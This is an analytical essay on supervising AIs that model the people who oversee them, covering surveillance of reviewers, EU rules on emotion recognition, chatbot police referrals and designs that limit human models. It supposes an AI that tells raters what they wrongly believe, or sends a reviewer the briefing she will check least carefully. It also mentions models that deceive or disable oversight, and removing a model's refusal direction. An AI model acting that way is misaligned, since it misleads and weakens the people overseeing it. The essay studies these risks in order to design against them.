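A detailed enough model of a person might itself matter morally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation, such as simulated minds that can suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that modelling people makes such beings more likely, because a model of a person may share the properties that make people matter morally.

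Mind crime differs from the other risks because it could happen while the system works as intended. Suppose the supervising AI predicts how the reviewer would react to bad news by simulating her distress in detail. If the simulation can suffer, the harm occurs even when the prediction is accurate and the resulting briefing is honest, so an audit of the briefing would not detect it. Running the simulation thousands of times a day would multiply the harm.

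Predicting a person doesn't usually require recreating her. Neither a record that she caught 9 of 12 planted errors nor a table of probabilities about her beliefs plausibly warrants moral concern. The concern becomes more serious as a model reproduces more of how someone thinks and feels. There is no agreed test for when a computation starts to matter morally, which is a reason to avoid unnecessary detail in human models but not to avoid all such models.

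A system built to predict people could also develop parts that pursue goals of their own. People plan towards goals, so a search for the best way to predict them may find something that also plans towards goals. For instance, to predict how a saboteur would hide a deletion, the supervising AI has to work out good ways to hide one, though working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling adds only a small amount to this risk.

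The distinction is less clear for language models. nostalgebraist argues that a model capable of predicting what a misaligned AI would do can also act like one if prompted to. One of the Anthropic co-authors replied that this would still be far from the worst case if the behaviour appeared only when someone deliberately prompted it, because the model could do other work, including monitoring, without behaving that way.

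### The cost of independence

A supervisor that knows nothing about people will miss many errors that people would object to. Suppose an agent tests a new email template by sending it to 4,000 customers at three in the morning. The agent has permission to send email, and the message contains nothing false. A supervising AI that checks only permissions would allow this, while one that can predict how customers will react would stop it.

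Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human models are difficult to avoid. Explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about, and it's hard to see how a system could turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling anyone. Even the transport problem contains information about people, because people will use the trains. It's therefore doubtful that a useful system can avoid human models altogether, and Kumar and Garrabrant don't present their arguments as decisive.

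The transport example can show how much a human model would have to improve the designs to justify the weaker audit. Suppose the model raises the share of good designs from 20% to 50%, but bad designs still pass the audit 60% of the time.

| Out of 100 designs | Without a human model | With a human model |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 18 | 45 |
| Bad designs that pass | 8 | 30 |
| Chance that a passing design is good | 69% | 60% |

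The city gets 27 more good designs and 22 more bad ones. This is an improvement only if the harm from a bad design is less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a good one. A passed audit would be as reliable as before only if the human model raised the share of good designs to 60%. The company might accept this trade-off for package updates that it can easily reverse, but probably not for deleting production data.

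Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether a system will model people at all, because modelling people is worthwhile only if it is done very well. For a supervising AI, the choice seems less absolute, since the company could let it model reviewers but keep it from collecting records about auditors or training on their findings. The AI would find an outside auditor harder to predict than a company engineer, though the auditor would still share many habits with the engineers whose writing the AI learned from.

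## Surveillance and power over the people who are modelled

A record of where the reviewer tends to make mistakes helps the supervising AI, but it would be just as useful to her manager, the police or a thief. Even if the company created the record only to decide which actions to send her, anyone with access to it could use it for other purposes.

### From a response time to a personnel file

Suppose the supervising AI logs how long the reviewer spends on each request. One day she starts answering faster, so the AI estimates a 70% chance that she is tired and sends the next few requests to a colleague.

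The company already has some power over the worker being modelled, because it decides what to log and she can refuse only by refusing the job. The engineer who chose the rule for estimating fatigue from response times also has some. The worker may not know that the estimate exists, so she wouldn't think to explain that she answered quickly because she had read the same changes the evening before.

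The estimate is useful for an afternoon. If the company keeps a year of estimates, they may show that she tires early on Mondays, or that her working pattern changed in March, when she was ill. Just storing the estimates can turn a state model into something close to a personal profile, even if nobody intended to build one.

In January her manager has to rank the team and finds the fatigue scores. Suppose three in ten of the warnings were false. A rule with that error rate can be accurate enough for routing requests, where a false warning means that a colleague handles a few extra ones, but far too inaccurate for an appraisal, where it counts against someone who did nothing wrong.

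The data can also leave the company. A vendor that hosts the supervising AI could compare reviewers across all its customers, and governments can demand any data the company or the vendor has kept. OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it receives for user data, in its report for late 2025 and on its *Trust & transparency* page for early 2026.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
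|---|---|---|
| Data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

A company can only hand over data it has stored. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The totals are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the growth may partly reflect more people using it.

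Someone who stole the supervisor's model of a reviewer would learn when she approves requests without reading them. In Turan's simulations, an attacker first had to wear the reviewer down with harmless requests. An attacker who had her fatigue curve could instead wait until she was tired. Her habits would also be much harder to change than a stolen password.

### How people behave when someone is scoring them

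People who know they are being measured change what they do, so the measure reflects their response to being watched as well as their work. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), the management scholar Ethan Bernstein describes a Chinese phone factory where workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but hid them by following the official procedure whenever a manager was watching. When Bernstein put curtains around some of the production lines, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%.

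Monitoring doesn't seem to make people work better on average. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined earlier studies of electronic monitoring at work and found correlations of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. These correlations are small and average over very different kinds of monitoring, so a well-designed system might do better. But a company shouldn't assume that watching its reviewers will make them more careful.

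Monitoring could even make reviewers less careful. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) gave people tasks on which they could cheat, and those who were told they were being monitored electronically cheated more. The researchers think this is because monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. If that applies to code review, the reviewer may come to think that catching bad commands is the supervising AI's job.

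The greater danger for oversight is that she stops voicing doubts. Suppose she has doubts about ten of today's actions, four of which are harmful. If she objects to all ten, she stops the four harmful actions and delays six safe ones, and the company's system records six mistaken objections. After a poor appraisal, she objects only when she is nearly certain, so she objects to just two of the harmful actions. Her record now shows no mistaken objections, but the other two harmful actions go ahead.

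The supervising AI would treat her silence as growing agreement and might send her fewer of the cases she used to question. Mitchell and colleagues propose signals of failing oversight, such as fewer requests for evidence. These would also become hard to interpret, because a reviewer who is afraid to ask questions looks the same in the log as one who has stopped caring.

### Who pays when the estimate is wrong

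Estimates of emotion are especially unreliable. The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites "serious concerns" about their scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person expresses them inconsistently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quote this passage to explain why the Act restricts emotion recognition.

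Emotion-recognition systems can also be biased against some groups. Lauren Rhue (2018) ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier than white players who were smiling just as much. Newer systems may have a smaller or different bias, but a company that buys one would have to test it on its own staff to find out.

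Estimates of attention can go wrong in similar ways. A reviewer who uses a screen reader or reads in her second language may take longer over every request than the colleagues whose response times set the threshold, and another may work in bursts. If the supervising AI classifies either as inattentive, she loses interesting work and perhaps a promotion, while the company sees only that requests have moved to someone else. Often, then, only the person harmed by the error has a reason to look for it.

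The EU's approval test for driver-distraction warnings shows how a test can leave groups out. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair apart from eyebrows, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). Manufacturers may include drivers with these features but don't have to, so a system could pass and still work badly for someone who wears glasses or a headscarf.

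### Driver monitoring

An error by one of these systems usually does little harm, because the system can only warn the driver. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must have one (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). At 50 km/h or more, it must show a visual signal and either sound or vibrate once the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for instance at a phone in her lap. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds.

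Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* points out that the rule requires neither facial recognition nor a camera facing the driver, although early reports described it as compulsory facial recognition. Manufacturers may use a camera, but the technical rules forbid the system from identifying the driver. Depending on the car, the driver can switch off the warnings or the whole system, but whatever she switches off comes back on when she next starts the car.

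*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires manufacturers to design driver-monitoring systems as closed loops that record and retain only the data they need. The systems must delete the data immediately after processing, and third parties may never have access to it. An insurer or employer therefore shouldn't be able to get a list of the times a driver looked at her phone, because no such list should exist.

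The same law treats crash recorders differently. Drivers can't switch them off, but the law compensates by restricting the data. The recorder may not store anything that identifies the car or its owner, and only national authorities may obtain the data, and only for accident research and analysis.

These protections apply to the systems that manufacturers must fit by law. A delivery company can still install its own camera in the cab and keep the footage, subject to general data-protection and employment law. The rules also let manufacturers adapt warnings to a driver's earlier behaviour, which requires some memory of it.

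A supervising AI could treat the reviewer in much the same way. If she gave several answers in under three seconds each, it could point this out on her own screen, suggest a break and delete the estimate, so her manager would never see it. The company would find it harder to tell whether the warnings work, but it could study that separately with volunteers.

### Emotions and psychological states at work

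The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

The European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, eye movements and typing rhythm. The meaning of what someone writes doesn't count as biometric data. The ban also doesn't cover fatigue, because the Act classes it as a physical state, not an emotion.

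A second law goes further for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery couriers or freelancers hired task by task. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. It also bars them from processing data about private conversations, collecting data while the person isn't working or offering to work, or trying to predict whether someone will join a union. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, according to Lexis+.

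The two laws would treat the reviewer's data quite differently. The last column applies only if the company hires her through a platform.

| What the supervising AI infers | AI Act's emotion ban | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration, from her typing rhythm | Banned | Banned |
| Frustration, from the wording of her comments | Not covered | Banned |
| Boredom, from her face | Banned | Banned |
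| Fatigue, from her typing rhythm | Not covered | Unclear, since fatigue may count as a psychological state |
| Intent to sabotage, from her typing rhythm | Banned, on the Commission's reading | Unclear |
| Her catch rate on planted errors | Not covered | Not covered by these limits |

The second row is a serious gap for this kind of work. The reviewer communicates mostly in writing, so the supervising AI would learn most about her mood from her comments. The boundary between fatigue and boredom is also hard to enforce, because both might cause slow, irregular typing. A company could label its estimate "fatigue" and use it to measure enthusiasm.

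The safety exception wouldn't help a company that wants to protect its database, because the Commission applies it only to protecting life and health, not property against theft or fraud. An employer may measure a worker's lack of concentration if it poses a specific danger, for example near dangerous machines. Even then, the employer should first consider whether something less intrusive would work, and may not use the data to assess the worker's performance. General monitoring of stress doesn't qualify, even if the company presents it as concern for wellbeing.

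The AI Act also bans using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. But the Commission considers that this ban normally doesn't cover private companies protecting their own interests, so a score for how likely the reviewer is to become a saboteur might fall outside it. Data-protection law would still apply.

Asking the reviewer for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because her employer also decides her pay and promotion. The Platform Work Directive addresses this by barring platforms from processing such data even with the worker's consent, whereas the EU's general data-protection law allows some fully automated decisions if the person explicitly agrees (Taylor Wessing, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2025). The Directive's main weakness is its scope, since a salaried engineer doing the same job as a platform freelancer gets none of this protection.

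### Chatbots that report their users

Chatbot companies have to decide what to do when users appear to be planning violence. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it routed these users' conversations to a small team that could ban accounts or contact the police (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*). At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

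OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag conversations or accounts, which trained staff then read in context. Staff may dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. If a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, but doesn't show them the conversation.

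The dispute over where to set the threshold grew after a school shooting killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's conversations about gun violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees examined them, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. Managers decided that the case didn't meet their standard of "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" and banned the account instead, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

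Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes a disagreement inside OpenAI before the shooting, when the company was making about 15 to 30 police referrals a year. Its investigators wanted many more, while its lawyers argued for privacy. The company also worried that police arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family. Victims' families have since filed seven lawsuits, and OpenAI says it would report the same account today.

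OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, over 25 times as many as before. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges.

Two cases show what can happen when OpenAI refers a user to law enforcement. In Florida, a man described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and a court later gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He was held for 54 days, then released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI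 gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo's account of the case comes from a news report and doesn't establish whether the referral was a mistake. But a person can't properly contest such evidence without seeing the whole conversation, since a threat typed during a role-play may read very differently on its own.

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people if real attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose 100 out of ten million users are planning an attack, and the system flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 harmless users. If the staff who read these conversations pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the others, the police would hear about 81 attackers and about 100 harmless people. Human review matters because it removes 99% of the false alarms in this example. But more than half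 of the referrals are still mistakes, so a count of referrals is of little use without a count of mistakes.

OpenAI's criteria are deliberately flexible, because someone planning an attack may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. This flexibility helps staff recognise veiled threats but makes it harder for users to know what might get them reported to the police. Other companies face the same criticism. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and objects that the company has published no threshold for them.

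### What makes monitoring acceptable

Driver monitoring is the easiest of these cases to defend, and the reasons for that can serve as a test for the others.

| | Distraction warnings in cars | Emotion recognition at work under the safety exception | Chatbot referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Return the driver's eyes to the road | Protect life and health | Prevent violence to others |
| Retention | Immediate deletion after processing | Only what is strictly necessary | No period given in OpenAI's account |
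| Use against the person | None | None in appraisals | Bans and police referrals |
| Ways to object | Switch it off | Data-protection and employment law | Appeal to OpenAI against a ban; the courts after an arrest |

Each condition makes up for weaknesses in the others. A driver hardly needs an appeals process, because the worst consequence is an unnecessary beep and no record survives. Chatbot referrals are meant to act against the person, so they can't meet the condition of never doing so. They therefore need a higher standard of evidence, a human decision and a way to put mistakes right, because an appeal to OpenAI may restore an account but can't undo a police visit.

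By this test, the company could reasonably use a fatigue estimate to offer the reviewer a break and then delete the estimate. If it wants to restrict her work for longer, it should show her the evidence and let someone other than the supervising AI hear her objection. It should not use the estimate in appraisals, even if it is accurate, because she would then have a reason to hide the fatigue the system is meant to detect. Suspected sabotage is closer to the chatbot case. The company may need to keep the evidence and act against her, but it should base its action on specific commands, not on a general profile of her character.

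### Watching everyone to prevent catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a case for extending supervision to the whole population. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

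In such a world, a few destructive people would be enough to devastate civilisation. If one person in ten million would use the weapon, there would be 800 such people among eight billion, and a police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Punishment afterwards would not help, because many attackers would expect to die and the damage would be irreversible. Bostrom concludes that civilisation might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing and, for some technologies, much stronger global governance.

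Bostrom illustrates such policing by imagining that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass suspicious ones to a human officer, who can intervene. This extends the company's escalation system to every part of life. Bostrom doesn't recommend building it now, and he warns that it could make a tyranny almost impossible to overthrow.

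A 2012 paper by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny", an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems around the world and in control of a large force of robots. The AI Nanny would hold back dangerous technologies, including more advanced AI, until people understood them better. Goertzel would limit its ability to change its own goals and require it to hand over power within 200 years. It would also have a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

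That last safeguard requires a model of what almost everyone on Earth would think if they were better informed. The Nanny would also influence what people know, so it could change their views as well as predict them. If it misjudged their wishes, they might have no way to overrule it, because its job would include stopping technologies that threaten its control.

The strongest argument for such a system is that the alternative might be extinction. If one undetected person could kill everyone, ordinary privacy objections would carry less weight. But this argument assumes that the destructive technology is cheap, easy to conceal and impossible to defend against. For many real dangers, it may be enough to control a few scarce materials or services, such as enriched uranium or the synthesis of dangerous DNA, and that kind of monitoring can have a narrow purpose and not affect most people.

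Universal monitoring would also make many more mistakes. A false alarm rate of 0.1%, as in the chatbot example, would wrongly flag eight million people. Many others would censor themselves. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by nearly 30% after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. A worldwide supervisor would need critics to notice its errors, but critics are the people most likely to fall silent. Nobody could leave a system that covers the whole world, whereas the reviewer can resign, complain to a regulator or find a company that treats her better.

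## Ways to limit what the supervisor knows about people

Any limit on what a supervising AI knows about people protects their privacy but makes the supervision less useful. If the AI keeps no file on a reviewer, her manager can't read it and a thief can't steal it, but the AI also can't tell that she approved overwriting a branch because of something she saw ten minutes earlier. Designs differ in how much useful supervision they give up.

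### Supervisors that know only technical subjects

The most restrictive design gives the supervisor information about software and none about the people who write or review it. Kumar and Garrabrant list several lines of safety research that don't depend on human models, and a company could build a simple supervisor from them. A formal specification states exactly what an agent may do, and a program checks each update against it. The specification could, for instance, forbid any update that changes who can read customer records. An impact measure penalises large side effects, so it would flag the deletion of data that has no other copy. Containment keeps the agent in a closed environment.

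A supervisor like this could stop an agent from deleting the production database and could test a backup by restoring it. It couldn't tailor a briefing to anyone's weaknesses, and auditors could trust its results more because it would have no information about what they look for. But it couldn't work out which job a user meant by "cancel my job", and it wouldn't flag an email to 4,000 customers at three in the morning as a problem. Someone would have to foresee each such problem and write a rule to prevent it.

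Keeping a capable system this ignorant of people is also difficult. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. A company's code, with its comments and variable names, contains far more. They expect an AI trained in randomly generated virtual worlds to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Such an AI might be very good at physics, but it couldn't understand written material such as bug reports.

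### The behaviorist design

Eliezer Yudkowsky's behaviorist design lets an AI model humans but limits how detailed those models can be. The entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that may model minds only with an approved class of models. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without theorising about thoughts.

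Arbital describes two ways to limit how an AI models people. The AI could detect when a problem starts to involve modeling a mind and hand it over to approved models. Alternatively, developers could use only algorithms they understand, prevent the AI from improving itself and never give it much ability to model people. At the company, the approved models might be track records. The supervising AI could look up how often the reviewer catches bad database changes and use this to decide whom to ask, but it couldn't try to work out why she approved a bad one.

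The AI would have to recognise every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people have partly shaped, which at a software company means almost everything. To predict whether a test will fail, for example, the AI may need to guess what the engineer who wrote it intended. Human monitors could approve each new subject instead, but Arbital notes that an AI might propose a new one every second.

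Arbital also suggests a possible exception that would let the AI model some of its programmers' intentions better, but not well enough to manipulate them. The company would need a similar exception for users, since the AI has to know what someone means by "clean up old branches". But knowledge that helps the AI interpret instructions can also help it manipulate people.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the entry that he would be shocked if people gave up so much performance for safety. He also doubted that the design makes the problem much easier, because an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault that will cause trouble in some other way. This is a good objection to relying on the design to control a very capable AI. It is a weaker objection to limiting personal data at the company, because a manager can misuse a detailed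 profile even if the AI that produced it has no fault.

### Hiding information about people

In 2021 Christiano worried that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what is true. He considered whether honesty might be easier to learn for an AI that knew too little about people to predict their answers.

Suppose raters score the supervising AI's reports on backups. The second set failed its integrity check, but most of the raters wrongly believe that it works. An AI that can predict this belief will score well by agreeing with them. An AI that has no information about the raters can only base its report on the failed check. It could still answer technical questions and report on what agents did, but it couldn't adapt a briefing to what the reviewer already knows.

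Christiano concluded that this probably isn't a good solution. Anything people make reveals something about how they think, and the AI may be able to work out how raters see the world from the scored answers alone. He also distrusts any method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system.

Developers could try to keep the supervisor ignorant about people by training a second AI to extract facts about people from the supervisor's internal activity, and penalising the supervisor whenever the second AI succeeds. But the second AI may already know those facts, so a correct answer doesn't show that it found them in the supervisor. Christiano would prefer methods that work even if the supervisor understands people well.

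### The dispute between Garrabrant and Shah

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind about Garrabrant's case for avoiding human models. By then, Garrabrant's main argument had become that such models make a system harder to oversee. He thought people might eventually be able to look inside an AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it was modeling people for legitimate reasons or to manipulate them.

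If a supervisor does only technical work, engineers at the company could add an alarm that goes off whenever its internal activity concerns the reviewer. The same alarm would go off constantly in a supervising AI that writes briefings for her, because writing them involves modeling her.

Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task comes closer to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about oversight and more doubtful about avoiding human models. One of his objections was that avoiding them reduces performance. A useful AI needs a lot of information about what people want, and an AI with that information can model them. Each yes-or-no fact about what the company wants halves the number of behaviours that could be right, so 20 such facts would narrow a million possibilities to about one. A rule against large side effects provides only a few of those facts. An AI with only this rule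 might never delete a database, but it might also do little that the company wants.

Shah also objects that avoiding human models rules out human oversight of the AI's thinking. If engineers rate the AI's reasoning, it learns what they consider good reasoning, which is knowledge about people. If they rate only its results, it may reach them in ways that nobody understands or would approve of.

Garrabrant accepted that this risk is real but wasn't sure whether it was greater or smaller than the risk from human models. He wanted researchers to work on both because so few were working on avoiding human models. Shah guessed that, as a complete plan, training with human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work as avoiding human models. He thought an AI confined to technical subjects would be safer if it were only somewhat smarter than people. A far more capable one might quickly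 learn about people on its own, which he found much more frightening.

Shah's view that the task largely determines how much an AI models people seems the most useful part of the conversation for the company. He guessed, using figures he admitted were made up, that rating an AI's reasoning might increase its information about people tenfold if it did physics, but by only 1% if it did marketing. Briefing a reviewer is much closer to marketing than to physics. Garrabrant's argument therefore doesn't help much with the part of the supervising AI that writes to the reviewer, but it is a good reason to keep human models out of parts that never need them, such as a program that tests backups.

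A reader of the transcript, annxhe, asked about a compromise in which an AI has unlimited technical skill but understands people only as well as a five-year-old does. Most five-year-olds pass the Sally and Anne test, so this AI might notice that the reviewer's belief about the branch was out of date. However, annxhe only raised the idea as a question and did not work out a design.

### Removing knowledge of people from language models

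Companies will probably build supervising AIs on language models, which learn about people from their training text even if nobody wants them to. Developers might want to remove theory of mind from some models because it is "dual-use", as Ward puts it. They have had some success in removing other kinds of knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. Their stricter filter searched the training text for suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtering did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the forbidden material. A few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training.

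The same method would be much harder to apply to psychology. Most text contains no virology terms, but a list that included "wants", "thinks" and "forgot" would match most stories, emails and bug reports. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard too much good data. Removing only the words wouldn't help much, because a bug report is useless without what the user wanted to do.

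Other methods change the training itself. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines unwanted knowledge to certain parameters so that developers can delete them afterwards. It cites earlier work in which a similar method still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to get worse at predicting it. Restoring the lost knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

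None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of how people think. Even if an experiment did remove it, the supervising AI could learn about a particular reviewer from what it reads while supervising. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt, and the supervising AI's prompt would continually include the reviewer's comments.

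Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, damaged trained models by altering parameters that mattered for theory-of-mind questions but not for predicting ordinary text. Altering as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters substantially lowered its theory-of-mind scores. But most of the models also did worse on a broad test of knowledge and struggled to repeat a passage accurately.

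Wu and colleagues trace the effect to rotary position encoding, a common method for tracking where words are in a text. They found no comparable set of parameters in models that don't use it. The damage therefore seems to affect a model's ability to follow a text more than any separate ability to understand minds. A supervising AI with this damage might misread the logs as well as the reviewer's beliefs.

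### Mind attribution and theory of mind

Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious. Kim, Street and colleagues tested whether this kind of safety training also weakens theory of mind (*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, 2026). In three small models, they found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and subtracted it, which stops a model from refusing requests on safety grounds.

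After this change, the models attributed more of a mind to chatbots, by 2.28 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also became more likely to describe themselves as conscious. Their scores on three tests of theory of mind didn't change significantly.

The experiment shows that safety training can change a model's answers about which things have minds without noticeably changing how well it predicts people. It doesn't show that theory of mind can be removed, because that ability stayed intact throughout. The change may still have had some effect on theory of mind, since one of the three scores fell by about four points, just short of statistical significance.

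This result matters to the company mainly because a supervising AI that has learned not to talk about the reviewer's state of mind might still be able to predict what she will do. Kim and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity associated with theory of mind in Llama 3 8B. Subtracting that pattern would test more directly whether developers can switch the ability off, but they don't report trying this.

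Developers who claim to have removed a supervisor's ability to model people would need a way to check. Aoshima and Akiyama propose measuring theory of mind in safety evaluations, in response to reports of models that deceive people or appear to disable oversight. A low score would still be weak evidence of safety, because a model can learn what wins approval without doing well on such tests.

For now, it is more practical to limit what the supervising AI does with its knowledge and which facts about particular people it can see. Limits on use are hard to get right. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* explains that leaving a person's state out of the reward isn't enough if that state affects something the reward includes. An AI rewarded for a reviewer's quick decisions would gain by making the reviewer anxious, even if anxiety weren't part of the reward. Limits on access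 are easier to enforce, because the company decides which logs the AI can read.

### Keeping only track records

The company could give the supervising AI only each reviewer's rate of catching errors on each kind of task. The AI could then send database changes to the engineer who most often catches errors in them. It would have no information about who was tired that day or why someone had approved a bad command, and a thief who stole the records would learn little about anyone's habits.

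Track records can mislead when they cover few cases. If the reviewer caught 9 of 12 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%. To measure a rate of 75% to within ten percentage points, the company would need about 72 planted errors. If she handles 60 requests a day and one in 20 is planted, this would take 24 working days. Ten reviewers together could provide as much data in two or three days, and the supervising AI would then need only the group's average.

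The average is less useful for choosing among reviewers, but it can still help set a threshold for escalation. Individual records also weaken any later audit of the supervising AI by the same reviewers.

### Deleting a state model after each shift

A state model could keep its data on the reviewer's own computer, as a car's distraction warning system keeps its data in the car. The model could delete everything when the reviewer's shift ends. During the shift, it could signal the supervising AI to send her next requests to someone else.

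The company's other records could still reveal the estimate. If her requests go to a colleague only when she is tired, anyone with the assignment log can tell when she was tired. The company could hide this by sometimes moving requests at random. Suppose she is tired on 10% of afternoons, and the system also reassigns her requests on 20% of the other afternoons. A reassignment would then mean only a 36% chance that she was tired. Over a year, someone could still notice that her requests were reassigned more often on Mondays.

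The estimate may not require much personal data. Experiments by Mou and colleagues suggest that a count of today's requests and a typical fatigue curve might be nearly as good, although they would miss someone who had slept badly.

### Confining a belief model to one case

In the overwritten-branch case, the supervising AI needs to establish which version the reviewer saw and what has changed since. It can work this out from the logs, warn her and delete its estimate of her beliefs once she has decided. The company could keep the command, the briefing and her answer to investigate mistakes later, but it wouldn't need to keep the AI's guesses about what she was thinking.

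This design lets the supervising AI correct false beliefs, which a track record or a state model can't do. It prevents the AI from building up a profile, but not from manipulating someone within the case. For example, an AI that knows the reviewer trusts the second set of backups can mislead her by not mentioning the failed check, even if it deletes its information about her an hour later.

A supervising AI that starts afresh each time would also miss sabotage spread across several actions. For example, someone could approve five commands over five weeks that are each harmless but together disable the backups. Investigators could still find the pattern in the stored commands, without any record of the person's beliefs or character.

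### Separating the estimate from the supervisor

The company could have a separate program estimate the reviewer's reliability and give the supervising AI only the score. The AI could use the score to decide whether to bring in a second engineer, without seeing the reviewer's response times, past mistakes or working hours.

Even a score can reveal a lot. If the program gives a number from 0 to 100 with every request, the AI can reconstruct her fatigue curve within a few weeks. It would learn less if the program gave only two answers, "one reviewer is enough" or "ask a second".

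A worse problem would arise if the AI could ask for a score on each draft of a briefing. It could submit ten drafts and send her the one that the program predicted she would review least reliably. This would let the AI manipulate her as effectively as if it could see the human model itself. The program should therefore produce the score once, before the briefing is written, based on the type of task and the number of requests she has already handled.

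The company must also prevent the supervising AI from building its own model of an engineer from her answers. It could remove names from requests and give the AI no memory of who answered earlier ones. Hiding identities is easier in a large team, since an AI that works with only two engineers could soon tell them apart by their writing. The separate program would still hold sensitive data, so the company would have to limit who can read the data and how long it is kept.

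### Letting reviewers see and correct the estimates

Reviewers could have the right to see and correct what the system has inferred about them. The supervising AI might display: "You last opened this branch at 10:05. Another engineer added work at 10:12." If the reviewer has already heard about the new work from a colleague, she can say so. Her correction also makes the AI's estimate of what she knows more accurate.

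These rights limit the harm from the AI's mistakes more than they limit what it knows. Someone other than the AI should handle disputes. The company may need to delay access when it suspects sabotage, to avoid warning the saboteur.

It is also harder to give people access to information about them that isn't written down. Researchers can read a few broad attributes, such as age and education, from a language model's internal activity, but they can't yet produce a full list of what it has inferred about someone.

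### Measures that need little or no modelling

Mitchell and colleagues collect many ways to support people who oversee agents, several of which require no estimate of what any individual is like. For example, everyone can take regular breaks, alternate between work with and without AI, and share long or high-stakes tasks with colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits keep working even when the reviewer's judgement gets worse.

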